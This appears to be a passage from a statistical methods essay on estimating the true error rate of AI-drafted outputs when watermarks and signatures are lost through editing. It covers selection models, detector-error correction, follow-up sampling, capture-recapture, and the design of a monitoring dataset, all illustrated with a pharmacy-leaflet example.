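The signature survives if the survival index is above zero. X and Z are recorded variables, such as commit size and team, and β and γ are their effects. U₁ and U₂ represent everything unrecorded. If careful developers write safer code and also don't remove signatures, U₁ and U₂ are positively correlated, and signed commits are safer than commits in general.

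Heckman assumed that U₁ and U₂ follow a joint normal distribution. The average score of the signed commits is then

Xβ + kλ

Here k reflects how strongly the unrecorded influences on security and survival are related, and λ depends only on the survival probability. λ is close to 0 when nearly all signatures survive and grows as fewer do. The analyst first uses the generation log to estimate each commit's survival probability, then calculates λ from it. The analyst then estimates β and k by running an ordinary regression on the signed commits with λ as an extra variable. Heckman thus treated selection bias as a case of the more familiar bias from leaving a relevant variable out of a regression.

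To separate kλ from Xβ convincingly, the analyst needs an *instrument*, which is something that changes signal survival but does not affect harm. Suppose the company randomly assigns developers to two equal groups with different default settings. Under one default, 40% of AI commits keep a signature, and under the other, 80% do. Signed commits average 72 points in the first group and 69 in the second. The default cannot have changed the code, so the three-point difference must come from selection, apart from chance. λ is 0.97 at 40% survival and 0.35 at 80%. Extending the line through the two averages to λ = 0, where every signature survives, gives an average of about 67 for all AI commits.

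The last step depends heavily on assuming a normal distribution. Without that assumption, the 80% group alone shows only that the overall average is between 55, if the unsigned commits would all score 0, and 75, if they would all score 100. The estimate of 67 is well inside this range, but a distribution with a different shape could give a different estimate from the same two averages.

Without an instrument, the method is much weaker. If larger commits are both less secure and more likely to lose their signature, commit size appears in both equations. The analyst can then separate its effect on security from its effect on selection only by assuming that λ follows a particular curve. Manski warned that small errors in such assumptions can cause large biases, and concluded that the model "trades one set of assumptions for another" rather than solving the selection problem.

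### Could a default setting serve as an instrument?

A change in a tool's default signature setting looks like a promising instrument, because many users never touch the setting. Visual Studio Code provides a test case. According to It's FOSS's *Typical Microsoft! Turns Out VS Code Was Adding Copilot*, the editor added an option, off by default, in March 2026 to name Copilot as co-author of a commit. In April, a Microsoft product manager proposed switching the default to the broadest setting, which covers any AI involvement, including inline completions. A colleague merged the change on April 16 without a release note.

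The new default was not announced, and developers who didn't know about it had no reason to write different code in response. Any change in the measured security of signed commits would therefore be more likely to come from selection.

However, the new default also added Copilot's name to commits written without it, even when users had disabled Copilot. Microsoft reversed the change after developers noticed. An analyst who compared signed commits from before and after April 16 would be comparing AI code with a mixture of AI and human code. Heckman's model requires that every signature mark an AI output and that only the signature's survival vary. The change therefore can't serve as an instrument unless a separate log shows which commits Copilot contributed to.

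A default change without that fault would still need checking. The same release might include a better model or a new security warning, which would also change the code. People who install updates quickly may also write different code from those who don't. Comparing users of the two versions in the same week would control for trends over time, but not for these differences. Randomly assigning the default would remove the differences between users.

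Even with a perfect default change, the analyst learns nothing directly about developers who always delete the signature. Their commits never appear in the surviving records under either setting, so the analyst can extend the result to them only by assuming a normal distribution. Estimating survival probabilities also requires the total number of AI commits, which a search of public repositories cannot provide.

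### When one person's decision hides the outcome

In some cases, with courts as the standard example, a single human decision determines whether anyone learns the outcome. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, studied whether an algorithm could improve on judges' decisions to release or jail defendants before trial, but crime outcomes were available only for the defendants whom judges had released. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) gave this difficulty its name. D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, explains that it remains a practical obstacle to evaluating AI systems because the data come from the same human decisions that the new system is supposed to improve.

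A pharmacist who reviews an AI draft makes a similar decision. An auditor can later check the dose if the pharmacist leaves the draft unmodified, because the watermark survives. If the pharmacist rewrites it, the auditor can't tell whether the draft was wrong unless a log kept the original. Without that log, the auditor doesn't know the error rate of the drafts as generated, which was 4.2% in the repair scenario.

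De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, point out that weighting often fails in such cases even if the data record everything the decision-maker knew, because some defendants are never eligible for release and no released defendant can represent them. The paper's remedy is to trust the experts where they almost always agree. If the estimated chance of release is below 5%, for instance, the analyst treats the defendant as someone who would have offended. This seems reasonable when experts base their decisions on the outcome itself. It would work badly for leaflets, because pharmacists may rewrite every leaflet of a certain type for style, and the auditor would then count all those drafts as wrong.

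Differences between decision-makers can narrow the range of possible error rates. Suppose the chain assigns drafts to pharmacists at random. A strict pharmacist leaves 20% of drafts unmodified, and 2% of those have a wrong dose. By Manski's method, the error rate of all the drafts is between 0.4% and 80.4%. A lenient pharmacist leaves 90% unmodified, and 4% of those have a wrong dose, so the range is 3.6% to 13.6%. Because the two received comparable drafts, both ranges apply to the same error rate, and the auditor can use the narrower one. It contains the true rate of 4.2% and is much narrower than the ordinary worst-case range from all the pharmacists together, which is 1.2% to 61.2%.

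Kolesár, Montiel Olea and Roth (2025), in *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments*, apply this reasoning to New York City judges. On average, the judges released 69.7% of Black defendants, and 22.9% of all Black defendants were released and then missed a hearing or were arrested again. Those averages alone imply that if the judges had released everyone, between 22.9% and 53.2% would have missed a hearing or been arrested again. By combining the ranges for individual judges, Kolesár and colleagues could also conclude that the additional people released would have higher rates of misconduct than those already released.

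The method requires that judges be assigned at random and that they affect the outcome only through the decision to release. For leaflets, the second condition is plausible if the outcome is whether the AI's draft contained a wrong dose, since a pharmacist cannot change a draft that already exists. It fails if the outcome is whether the final leaflet is wrong, because two pharmacists who edit the same draft may leave different errors in it. The method does not require judges to agree on who is most dangerous, an assumption that earlier work often made and that tests frequently reject.

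Comparing decision-makers gives no direct information about cases they all treat the same way. Kolesár and colleagues considered a quota that would make stricter judges release as many people as the most lenient tenth of judges do. Without further assumptions, the data placed no limit on how many of the newly released people would offend, because the stricter judges might choose people whom no judge currently releases. Kolesár and colleagues got a useful range only by assuming a limit on how often judges disagree, based on data from panels of judges who had ruled on the same cases. Similarly, if every pharmacist rewrites all draft leaflets on children's doses, comparing pharmacists cannot show how often those drafts are wrong.

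### A single estimate or a range?

Statisticians have long disagreed about whether worst-case ranges are worth reporting. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) reports that the survey statistician William Cochran used them for missing data in 1953 but gave them up because they were often too wide. Manski revived them and argued that researchers should calculate them routinely. He thought economists had neglected them partly because of a "historical fixation" on exact answers.

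The main argument for reporting a range is that readers can trust it without accepting any claim about why data are missing. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) calls the range a logical starting point and warns that assuming data are missing at random gives a single number but may greatly reduce credibility. For selective labels, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) also generally obtains only ranges. It gets exact answers by assuming that outcomes are missing at random and that every kind of case has a real chance of being observed. The second assumption fails for edited leaflets that never keep their watermark.

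The argument for a single estimate is that people have to make decisions, and a range of 1.2% to 61.2% rarely helps them. An insurer, for example, has to set one premium. If the auditor has good evidence that editing is unrelated to harm, giving only the range would ignore that evidence. If the auditor also states the assumption behind the estimate, another analyst can criticize it, replace it and recalculate.

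Reporting only a range can also hide what the data establish. *Instrumental Variables* (2014) makes this objection to some of the work that followed Manski's. Two datasets can give the same range for a whole population even though only one contains strong evidence about part of it. The paper recommends reporting the estimate for that part alongside the range for the whole. For the pharmacy chain, that means reporting an error rate of 3% for unmodified leaflets, with its sampling error, and a range of 1.2% to 61.2% for all leaflets.

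This seems the best approach for surviving records, with any narrower range or single estimate listed next to the assumption behind it. An auditor who publishes 3% as the error rate of "AI leaflets" is assuming that c is exactly 1, since the figure is right for all leaflets only in that case. If the decision depends on the 5% limit, the auditor should add that the edited leaflets would need about 2.1 times the error rate of the unmodified ones to exceed it. The chain's managers can then decide whether that is likely, or pay for a sample of edited leaflets.

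## Using a second measurement to recover what was lost

An auditor who measures something besides the surviving records can replace assumptions about edited outputs with evidence. The auditor could test how often the detector works, inspect a random sample of edited outputs, or use a separate list of incidents. In the pharmacy chain's repair scenario, 120 unmodified and 60 edited leaflets had a wrong dose. All three methods can recover the total of 180, but each can also give a wrong answer without any sign of error.

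### Correcting for detector error

In 1978, Rogan and Gladen published a formula that estimates how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It also works for a watermark detector. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive it from the two ways a test can come back positive. Let π be the true share of AI-drafted texts in a collection, d the detection rate, and f the share of human texts that the detector wrongly flags. The share of all texts that it flags is then

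p = dπ + f(1 − π)

and solving for π gives

π = (p − f) / (d − f)

Suppose the auditor wants to know how many of the chain's 14,000 leaflets began as AI drafts. In fact 10,000 did, and pharmacists wrote the other 4,000. The detector flags all 4,000 unmodified AI leaflets, none of the 6,000 edited ones and 1% of the human ones, which makes 4,040 leaflets, or 28.86% of the total. Its detection rate on the AI leaflets is 40%, so the formula gives an AI-drafted share of (0.2886 − 0.01)/(0.40 − 0.01), or 71.4%, which is 10,000 leaflets.

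The auditor is more likely to have a detection rate that the provider measured on clean outputs. Here that rate would be 100%, and the formula would give 28.1%, or about 3,900 leaflets. This estimate would correct for false alarms but not for the undercount.

Edwards and colleagues state the general requirement that error rates be transportable to the study that uses them. According to *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), the correction still works if the true share differs between the test collection and the real data, as long as the detector has the same error rates on each kind of text in both. The auditor could therefore use a test collection that is half AI text, even though AI drafted 71% of the chain's leaflets. But the AI texts in it would need the same mix of edited and unmodified texts as the chain's AI-drafted leaflets.

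That mix can also change. If staff edited 70% of the AI leaflets the following year instead of 60%, the true detection rate would fall to 30%. An auditor who kept using 40% would report about 7,400 AI leaflets and conclude that the chain was using AI less.

Estimating the total number of incidents requires the detection rate for harmful leaflets. The watermark survives on 40% of all AI leaflets but on two thirds of those with a wrong dose. Dividing the 120 known incidents by two thirds gives the correct total of 180. Dividing by 0.4 instead would give 300.

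False alarms are easier to measure than misses, because nearly all text from before ChatGPT is human. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (Elazar and Antoniak, 2026) used older papers to correct its estimates of how many recent research papers AI had written. One of its methods, Alpha, estimates the AI share of a group of papers from their adjectives. An earlier evaluation had put Alpha's error below 2.4%, but Alpha estimated that AI had written 13.1% of computer science review papers from 2020 to 2022. Misses can't be checked against an archive in the same way, because nobody knows which recent papers AI wrote. Visokay and colleagues had the same problem with web pages.

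Even when the error rates apply, the corrected estimate can be very uncertain. In an example from Edwards and colleagues, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) in an East African health study had a positive rapid test for HIV. The corrected rate is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the data are compatible with anything from zero to almost 10%. Most of that uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate, which was estimated from only 32 people without HIV in a validation study.

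Comparing groups is riskier still. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had a language model grade two other models' answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the raw grades put it 12.7 points behind. The Rogan–Gladen correction, with the same error rates for both models, widened that gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49. This correction made the comparison worse because the grader was much less accurate on Gemma's answers. Using separate error rates gave a difference near zero, but with an interval from −64 to +53 points. An auditor who uses one detection rate for two drafting tools takes the same risk if staff edit one tool's drafts more heavily.

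The formula can reveal that a detection rate is too low by giving an impossible result. With 28.86% of leaflets flagged, a detection rate of 25% would mean that AI had drafted 116% of them. The formula can't reveal a rate that is too high, which is the usual error when the rate is measured on clean test outputs.

### When the detector finds nothing

In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (June 2026) reported a case that the formula cannot correct. They studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders for a Singapore coffee brand. In one batch, an automatic quality gate flagged none of the 100 test conversations, while human review confirmed 23 distinct defects. Defects in the wider study included carts missing items that the agent treated as added, and orders that customers could not confirm.

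If the flagged share is zero and there are no false alarms, the corrected estimate is zero divided by the detection rate, which is zero whether that rate is 20% or 1%.

A zero can still be informative if the auditor knows the detector works. If the gate reliably caught 20% of defective conversations, finding none in 100 would suggest, with 95% confidence, that at most about 15% were defective. But this gate could not catch quality defects, so its count of them was a structural zero. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. A language model also graded the conversations, and in a set of 220 it noted a suspected bug in 125. Its grades did not feed into the gate, so none of those notes led to a failure.

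For a gate that does flag something, Zhang and colleagues calculate that a reported defect rate of 10% could mean a true rate of 29% to 56%. This is only a rough illustration, because they did not measure the gate's false-alarm rate and based its detection rate on recurring patterns of defects instead of individual conversations. The test conversations also included an unusually large number of the situations that the gate handles worst.

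### Inspecting a random sample of edited outputs

An auditor with a generation log can draw edited outputs at random and have a person check them. Suppose the person checks 500 of the 6,000 edited leaflets and finds a wrong dose in 5. That 1% rate implies about 60 wrong doses among all the edited leaflets. With the 120 in the unmodified leaflets, the total is about 180.

With only 5 cases, the estimate is imprecise. The exact 95% interval for 5 in 500 is about 0.33% to 2.32%, or 20 to 139 edited leaflets with wrong doses. This puts the total between 140 and 259, and the overall error rate between 1.4% and 2.6%. That range is far narrower than the worst-case range of 1.2% to 61.2%, and it excludes the 3% rate found in the surviving records. Inspecting 2,000 edited leaflets and finding 20 wrong doses would narrow the total to roughly 160 to 200.

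Finding no wrong doses would also be informative. If all 500 leaflets were correct, the auditor could be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.6% of the edited leaflets, or 36 in all, were wrong. This differs from the ordering agent's zero because the inspector could have found a wrong dose if there had been one.

The method works only if the auditor can inspect nearly every leaflet in the sample. Suppose the branches cannot find 50 of the 500, and the other 450 contain the 5 wrong doses. The full sample could then contain from 5 to 55, which implies 60 to 660 among all the edited leaflets. Missing a tenth of a small sample can therefore add more uncertainty than sampling error does.

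Inspectors also make mistakes. Zhang and colleagues had two people independently read 80 of the ordering agent's conversations. One found defects in 15 and the other in 9, with only 8 in common. If the pharmacy's inspector overlooked a fifth of the wrong doses, the estimate for edited leaflets would fall from 60 to 48 on average.

Statisticians call this design double sampling. *Adjusting for Misclassification* (2013) credits it to Tenenbein, who proposed in the early 1970s that researchers classify every unit with a fallible method and check a subsample with an accurate one. The paper develops a related design for a US agricultural survey in which some farms had been misclassified as non-farms. For the leaflets, the watermark search is the fallible method and the inspection is the accurate one.

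### Verification bias

Medical researchers face a similar problem, called verification bias, when they give the definitive test mainly to patients who screened positive. The screening test then seems to miss fewer cases than it does, because few patients who screened negative get the definitive test.

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example in which 500 patients have a scan for cancer. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among the patients with biopsies, the scan catches 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%.

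Begg and Greenes proposed a correction that applies the cancer rate among biopsied patients to everyone with the same scan result. This gives about 67 cancers among the patients with abnormal scans and 50 among those with normal ones, so the scan detects only 57% of cancers.

The leaflet calculation works the same way. The watermark search found 120 of the 125 wrong doses in the leaflets the auditor has inspected, or 96%. The other 5 came from the follow-up sample, and scaling them up to 60 lowers the share to 120 of 180, or 67%.

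The correction assumes the data are missing at random, meaning that among patients with the same test result, the decision to do a biopsy is unrelated to whether they have cancer. Doctors violate this assumption if they order biopsies for the patients who worry them most. An auditor would violate it by inspecting only edited leaflets that had drawn complaints, and would probably overestimate the error rate. Random selection avoids the problem. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* (Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues, 2022) passes on the recommendation that a random share of patients with negative results have the definitive test.

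In the prostate cancer study that Day and colleagues analysed, 221 of the 403 men with complete results tested negative on all three screening tests. Only one of those 221 had a biopsy, which was done because software had detected a suspicious lesion. With just one biopsy result, the Begg–Greenes formula can only estimate that either all of the other 220 had cancer or none did.

Small follow-up samples are unreliable even when they are random. In Cronin and Vickers's example, finding one cancer instead of two among the 40 biopsied patients with normal scans would raise the corrected detection rate from 77% to 87%. For the leaflets, each additional wrong dose in the sample adds 12 to the estimated total.

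### Capture–recapture

An auditor who cannot draw a random sample may still have a second list of incidents, such as complaints from users. Capture–recapture estimates how many incidents are missing from both lists from how much the lists overlap. Ecologists developed it to count wild animals by marking those they caught and checking how many in a later catch had marks.

Suppose users reported 45 wrong doses, and 30 of these are among the 120 that the watermark search found. Users therefore reported 25% of the incidents found by watermark. If they reported 25% of all incidents, the total is 45/0.25, or 180. This is the Lincoln–Petersen formula,

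N = n₁ × n₂ / m

where n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the two lists and m is the number of incidents on both.

The formula assumes that users report incidents in edited leaflets at the same rate as those in unmodified ones, and its estimate would be wrong if they didn't. All 120 incidents found by watermark are in unmodified leaflets, so the other 15 reports concern edited leaflets, and 15 is 25% of 60.

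| Share of edited incidents users report | Reports in total | Estimated incidents | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30 | 120 | 120 to 120 |
| 10% | 36 | 144 | 126 to 161 |
| 25% | 45 | 180 | 148 to 209 |
| 50% | 60 | 240 | 187 to 287 |

The intervals come from Chapman's version of the formula, which adjusts for small counts. Only the interval in the 25% row contains the true total. If users report no edited incidents, the interval shrinks to a single number, and the auditor seems to have perfect evidence that nothing is missing.

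An auditor can easily end up in the 0% row by accident. A patient who complains about a wrong dose probably doesn't know whether an AI drafted the leaflet. If the auditor uses a watermark to identify complaints that involve AI, the 15 complaints about edited leaflets drop out and the estimate falls to 120. The auditor needs another way to connect complaints with AI drafts, such as a generation log.

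False reports raise the estimate. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) shows that if one list is complete and correct, the formula overstates the total by a factor equal to the second list's length divided by its number of correct entries. In the leaflet example, 15 mistaken complaints would lengthen the users' list from 45 to 60 and increase the estimate from 180 to 240.

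A random sample can serve as the second list, which removes the need to assume that users report both kinds of incident equally. Doerfler, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting*, call such a sample an "anchor stream". The other list can then be unrepresentative, like the records of a voluntary flu-testing programme. One version of their estimate divides the number of new cases in the sample by the chance of being sampled, then adds the cases already on record. For the leaflets, that chance is 500/6,000, or 1/12, so the estimate is 5/(1/12) + 120 = 180, the same as in the follow-up calculation. *A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics* (2022) recommends drawing the sample after the voluntary list closes, so that being selected can't affect who volunteers.

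### Sources that lose the same records

*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) is the largest recent test of capture–recapture on AI records. Theodoro replayed recorded sessions of AI agents while repeatedly shutting down the software that collects their logs. Each action could leave a trace in two activity logs and in the final state of the system, such as a changed customer record. In the main test, an average of 6.8% of actions were missing from all three.

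Comparing the activity logs with the final state produced 95% intervals that contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 runs (97%). Theodoro had excluded another 23 runs for technical faults, and counting all of those as failures would lower the success rate to 90%.

Comparing only the two activity logs with each other worked in just 10 of the 277 runs. The same outages affected both logs, so they lost many of the same actions. Their large overlap made them look nearly complete, and the estimates were too low by an average of 54 actions, in runs of 316 to 353 actions.

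Theodoro also simulated a subtler failure, in which the logs were a fifth more likely to lose actions that left no trace in the final state. The interval then contained the true number only 18.7% of the time, but it was barely wider than before, and nothing in the output revealed the problem. Theodoro therefore recommends checking how the records are made and lost before trusting the estimate. For AI outputs, that means checking whether the edits that remove a watermark also make a user less likely to report the error, as might happen when a pharmacist rewrites a leaflet in a more confident style.

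Two AI systems may also make a poor pair of sources. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) compared criticisms of 82 scientific papers and found 21% overlap between pairs of AI reviewers and 3% between pairs of human reviewers. An auditor who used two AI checkers as the two lists could mistake overlap caused by the checkers' similarity for evidence that few errors remained.

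Human checkers can share blind spots too. For the two people who read the ordering agent's conversations, the formula gives 15 × 9/8, or about 17 defective conversations, one more than they found between them. This estimate would be too low if both tended to overlook the same subtle defects.

### AI incident databases as a second source

No study appears to have applied capture–recapture to AI incident databases. The closest work estimates other quantities, such as how many agent actions are missing from logs. Theodoro also cites projects that used the method to judge how complete an AI security audit was and to count labelling errors found by AI judges. The labelling project's intervals were valid but too wide to improve on a raw count.

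The overlap between two of the best-known databases, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, would be hard to interpret. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), the OECD's monitor finds incidents by scanning reputable media, while the AI Incident Database encourages users to submit reports. But *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) notes that incident databases rely on media coverage, which favours large, English-speaking companies. Both databases will probably include a widely reported chatbot scandal and miss a wrong dose in a local pharmacy's leaflet. The overlap would then make them look more complete than they are.

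Matching the entries would also be difficult. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* explains that the two databases define incidents differently. The OECD monitor groups news articles within a four-day window, so later coverage can turn one incident into several entries, while the AI Incident Database sometimes covers closely related events under one title. If two databases had 1,000 incidents each and 400 in common, the formula would give 2,500 in total. If the analyst recognised only half of the matches, it would give 5,000. In Theodoro's simulations, when 5% of the lines in all three logs were duplicated, only 9.4% of the intervals contained the true count.

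Shared media coverage pushes the estimate down and missed matches push it up, so an analyst could not tell whether the result was too high or too low. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which collects public reports of failures by AI agents, warns that its counts depend on who publishes and that none of them estimates how common incidents are.

Incident records can support the method if the sources are suitable. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) uses the pattern of which reporting systems recorded each fatal incident to estimate how many incidents none of them recorded. For AI, a company's automated monitors and its users' complaints might be a better pair than two public databases, because they find incidents in different ways. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services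 in which people, not monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. To estimate how many incidents both sources missed, the company would also need to record every incident that both caught, and check that users were as likely to report incidents the monitors missed as incidents the monitors caught.

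## Designing a monitoring dataset that includes edited outputs

An auditor can correct for lost signals only if someone recorded the outputs, tracked the edits or tested the detector. An organisation often can't reconstruct this information afterwards, but it can collect most of it at modest cost if it plans the dataset in advance. The design has seven steps. European law provides for some of what they require, mainly the marks and the tools for detecting them.

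### What EU law supplies

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required providers of generative AI to put machine-readable marks on the audio, images, video and text their systems produce, and to give people a way to detect them. Providers of older systems had until 2 December to comply. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

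The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) sets out one way to comply. Signing is voluntary, and the Commission says about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July 2026. Signatories generally put a watermark and signed, time-stamped metadata on images, audio, video and files such as PDFs. Free-form text cannot carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark.

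The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which are not legally binding, do not require marks on source code, very short outputs such as image captions, or messages that only machines read. They also exempt standard editing, such as grammar correction and AI translation.

Neither the guidelines nor the Code requires a generation log, although the Code's first draft did require logging "where necessary", according to Freshfields. The guidelines do not require providers to keep a full history of where content came from and how it changed. Article 50 is meant to help people recognise AI content, not to count its failures, so an organisation that needs a reliable count of those failures will usually have to keep its own log.

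### 1. Name the target population

The pharmacy chain in the repair scenario has three error rates, each correct for a different set of texts. A wrong dose appeared in 4.2% of the AI's drafts, 1.8% of the leaflets that patients received and 3% of the leaflets that kept their watermark. Someone choosing between drafting tools needs the 4.2%, while someone responsible for patient safety needs the 1.8%.

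The auditor should choose the population before collecting any data. One usable definition is "all leaflets that patients received this year and that began as an AI draft". It excludes drafts that staff threw away, which would inflate the denominator. If staff had discarded another 2,000 drafts, the log would list 12,000, and dividing the 180 wrong leaflets by 12,000 would give 1.5% instead of 1.8%.

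### 2. Record outputs when the system produces them

The total number of AI drafts must not depend on which signals survive, so each draft has to be logged before anyone can edit it. For most drafts, a short entry with an identifier, the time, the tool and its settings, the length and the document type is enough. Similarly, a software team can record at each commit which coding tool the developer used.

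The chain can log a short entry for every draft but keep the full text of only a random tenth. For 10,000 leaflets, that would leave about 600 edited leaflets with their original drafts, enough for a follow-up sample of 500. The software should make the random selection, because branch managers might leave out drafts that made them look bad.

If even short entries for every draft are too much, the chain can log a random tenth of the drafts and still estimate the error rate, though less precisely. If inspectors checked all 1,000 of the resulting leaflets and found 18 with wrong doses, the 95% interval for the error rate would run from about 1.1% to 2.8%.

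A provider's log may be a poor substitute for the chain's own log. Under the Code, signatories that choose to log outputs must let users control what the log contains and how long it is kept. An organisation that wants to hide its riskiest outputs could therefore keep them out of the log, which would create a new selection bias.

Providers may also study how people use their models. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that the EU's AI Office considers such studies a possible part of monitoring under a separate code for general-purpose AI models. But a provider usually cannot see what a pharmacist does with a draft after copying it into another program.

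### 3. Link later versions to the original

The most reliable way to link an AI draft to its edited version is an edit history, in which the software records the previous version's identifier with each new version. If staff copy drafts into a program that keeps no history, the auditor can compare the texts instead. One method splits the draft into overlapping sequences of five words and measures the share that also appears in the final leaflet.

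That share falls quickly as people edit. If a pharmacist replaces 10% of the words at scattered places, about 59% of the sequences stay intact (0.9⁵). The share drops to 17% when 30% of the words are replaced and to 3% when half are. A rule that links any pair sharing at least 10% of the draft's sequences would miss most leaflets with much more than a third of their words changed. A lower threshold would find more of them but also link unrelated leaflets that contain the same standard warnings. The auditor should remove standard passages first and test the threshold on pairs whose history is known.

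Word matching also fails when someone translates a draft. A heavily rewritten or translated leaflet has usually lost its watermark too, so dropping every unmatched draft would bring back the original bias. The dataset should keep these drafts and record their fate as unknown. If 500 of 10,000 drafts are recorded this way, the worst-case range for the error rate is about 5 percentage points wide, even if inspectors check all the other leaflets.

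The link should record that a leaflet is derived from an AI draft, not that an AI wrote it. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) points out that a communications team could put an AI mark on a press release that people drafted just by having Claude tidy it up.

The dataset therefore needs to show which version came first, and whether a wrong dose was already in the AI's draft or entered later.

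### 4. Store the signal's status instead of a verdict

Each record should give the signal's status as *present*, *absent*, *not checked* or *not supported*, never as "AI" or "human". *Absent* means a suitable detector found no signal. *Not supported* means the tool does not reliably mark this kind of output. For example, Anthropic warns that some older models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, may not reliably watermark text when a developer changes settings such as the temperature. The log should therefore include the tool's settings.

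Combining absent, unchecked and unsupported signals into one category distorts the survival probability. Suppose that among 1,000 leaflets, the signal is present in 400, absent in 300, not checked in 200 and not supported in 100. The signal survived in 400 of the 700 checked leaflets, or 57%. Counting the unchecked and unsupported leaflets as losses would give 40%. The 57% applies only to supported leaflets, and only if the unchecked ones resemble the checked ones.

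Testing the draft before anyone edits it also helps, because many short texts have no detectable watermark to begin with. In those cases, someone who checked only the final leaflet would wrongly attribute the missing watermark to editing.

The auditor should also keep the detector's exact result. Nemecek and colleagues note that Google's released detector can return "uncertain", which is different from finding no watermark. Under the Code, a user can download a signed detection result that includes the time and a *hash*, a short code computed from the submitted content. Changing even one character produces a different hash, so an auditor can later prove which version the detector checked.

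### 5. Follow up a random sample of edited outputs

Inspectors then check for wrong doses in a random sample of all the leaflets that the auditor can identify as edited, including those the auditor could not match to a draft. They should apply the same standard to edited and unmodified leaflets, ideally without knowing which is which.

The chain can decide the sample size in advance. If it expects about 1% of edited leaflets to have a wrong dose and wants a margin of error of half a percentage point either way, it needs to inspect about 1,500 edited leaflets.

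The chain can also inspect risky types of leaflet more often, provided it records each leaflet's chance of selection. If inspectors check one in four edited leaflets for children and one in 20 for adults, each wrong dose they find in a children's leaflet counts as 4 and each one in an adult leaflet as 20. If errors are more common in children's leaflets, the chain would overstate the overall error rate without these weights.

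### 6. Plant test outputs with known edits

To measure directly how often the signal survives editing, the auditor can generate test leaflets, edit them in known ways and run the detector on the results. The edits might include light rewording, full paraphrase and translation, with some copies left unedited for comparison. The auditor must label these leaflets as tests in the dataset, and they should never reach patients.

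With 100 tests for each combination of tool, length and edit, the margin of error is at most about 10 percentage points. Two tools, three lengths and five kinds of edit would take 3,000 tests a month. Software can make many of the edits, but staff should make some too, since people may edit differently. If the detector finds no watermark in 100 rewritten leaflets, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of such leaflets keep a detectable watermark.

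The auditor then weights the test results by how common each level of editing is in real leaflets. Suppose the watermark survives in 95% of unmodified leaflets, 60% of lightly edited ones and 2% of rewritten ones. If these groups make up 40%, 35% and 25% of a month's leaflets, overall survival is 59.5%. If the mix shifts to 30%, 30% and 40% the next month, survival falls to 47.3%. The detector would find about a fifth fewer leaflets, although neither the watermark nor the number of AI drafts had changed.

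Planted tests cannot show whether staff edit harmful drafts more heavily than harmless ones. Only the inspection of real edited leaflets can show that.

Checking text for a watermark requires access to a detector. Stellman (2026), in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*, reported on 20 November that most people still could not test text for Claude's watermark. Anthropic has given access to regulators, researchers and similar groups, and to select companies that must check their own Claude outputs to meet their legal obligations. Anyone can use Anthropic's free Content Checker on files, but it looks for signed metadata, not text watermarks.

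The European Commission's Code allows such limits on text detectors because their results can be misleading. But signatories must give verified experts, such as independent researchers, free access with no cap on requests. A university team could therefore run the 3,000 monthly tests, while a pharmacy chain might need to work with such a team.

The Code requires providers to run similar tests themselves, measuring detection for content of different lengths and after edits such as word substitution, paraphrasing, cropping and screenshots. These results could save an auditor some work, but the provider cannot know how a particular chain's staff edit outputs.

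### 7. Publish counts with survival estimates and bounds

A published count should include the total number of outputs, the number of surviving records, the survival estimates and a range for what the search could have missed. For the pharmacy chain, the statement could read:

Patients received 10,000 leaflets that began as AI drafts. Inspectors found a wrong dose in 120 of the 4,000 that kept a watermark and in 5 of a random 500 of the other 6,000. Together, these results give an estimated total of 180 leaflets with a wrong dose (95% interval 140 to 259). In tests, the detector found the watermark in all 100 unedited leaflets and in none of 100 rewritten ones.

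If nobody had inspected the edited leaflets, the statement would have to give the worst-case range of 1.2% to 61.2% instead of an estimate.

The record for one of the edited leaflets might look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Output identifier | L-1042 |
| Time, tool and settings | 3 November 2026, 10:14; drafting tool A, default settings |
| Length and type | 412 tokens; adult leaflet |
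| Full text kept | Yes, until 3 February 2027 |
| Use | Given to patients |
| Relation to the draft | Derived from it, according to the edit history |
| Share of five-word sequences kept | 12% |
| Signal in the draft | Present (watermark) |
| Signal in the final version | Absent |
| Detector result | Signed result, 5 November 2026 |
| Chance of inspection | 1 in 12 |
| Inspection result | Wrong dose |
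| Origin of the error | Already in the AI draft |
| Planted test | No |

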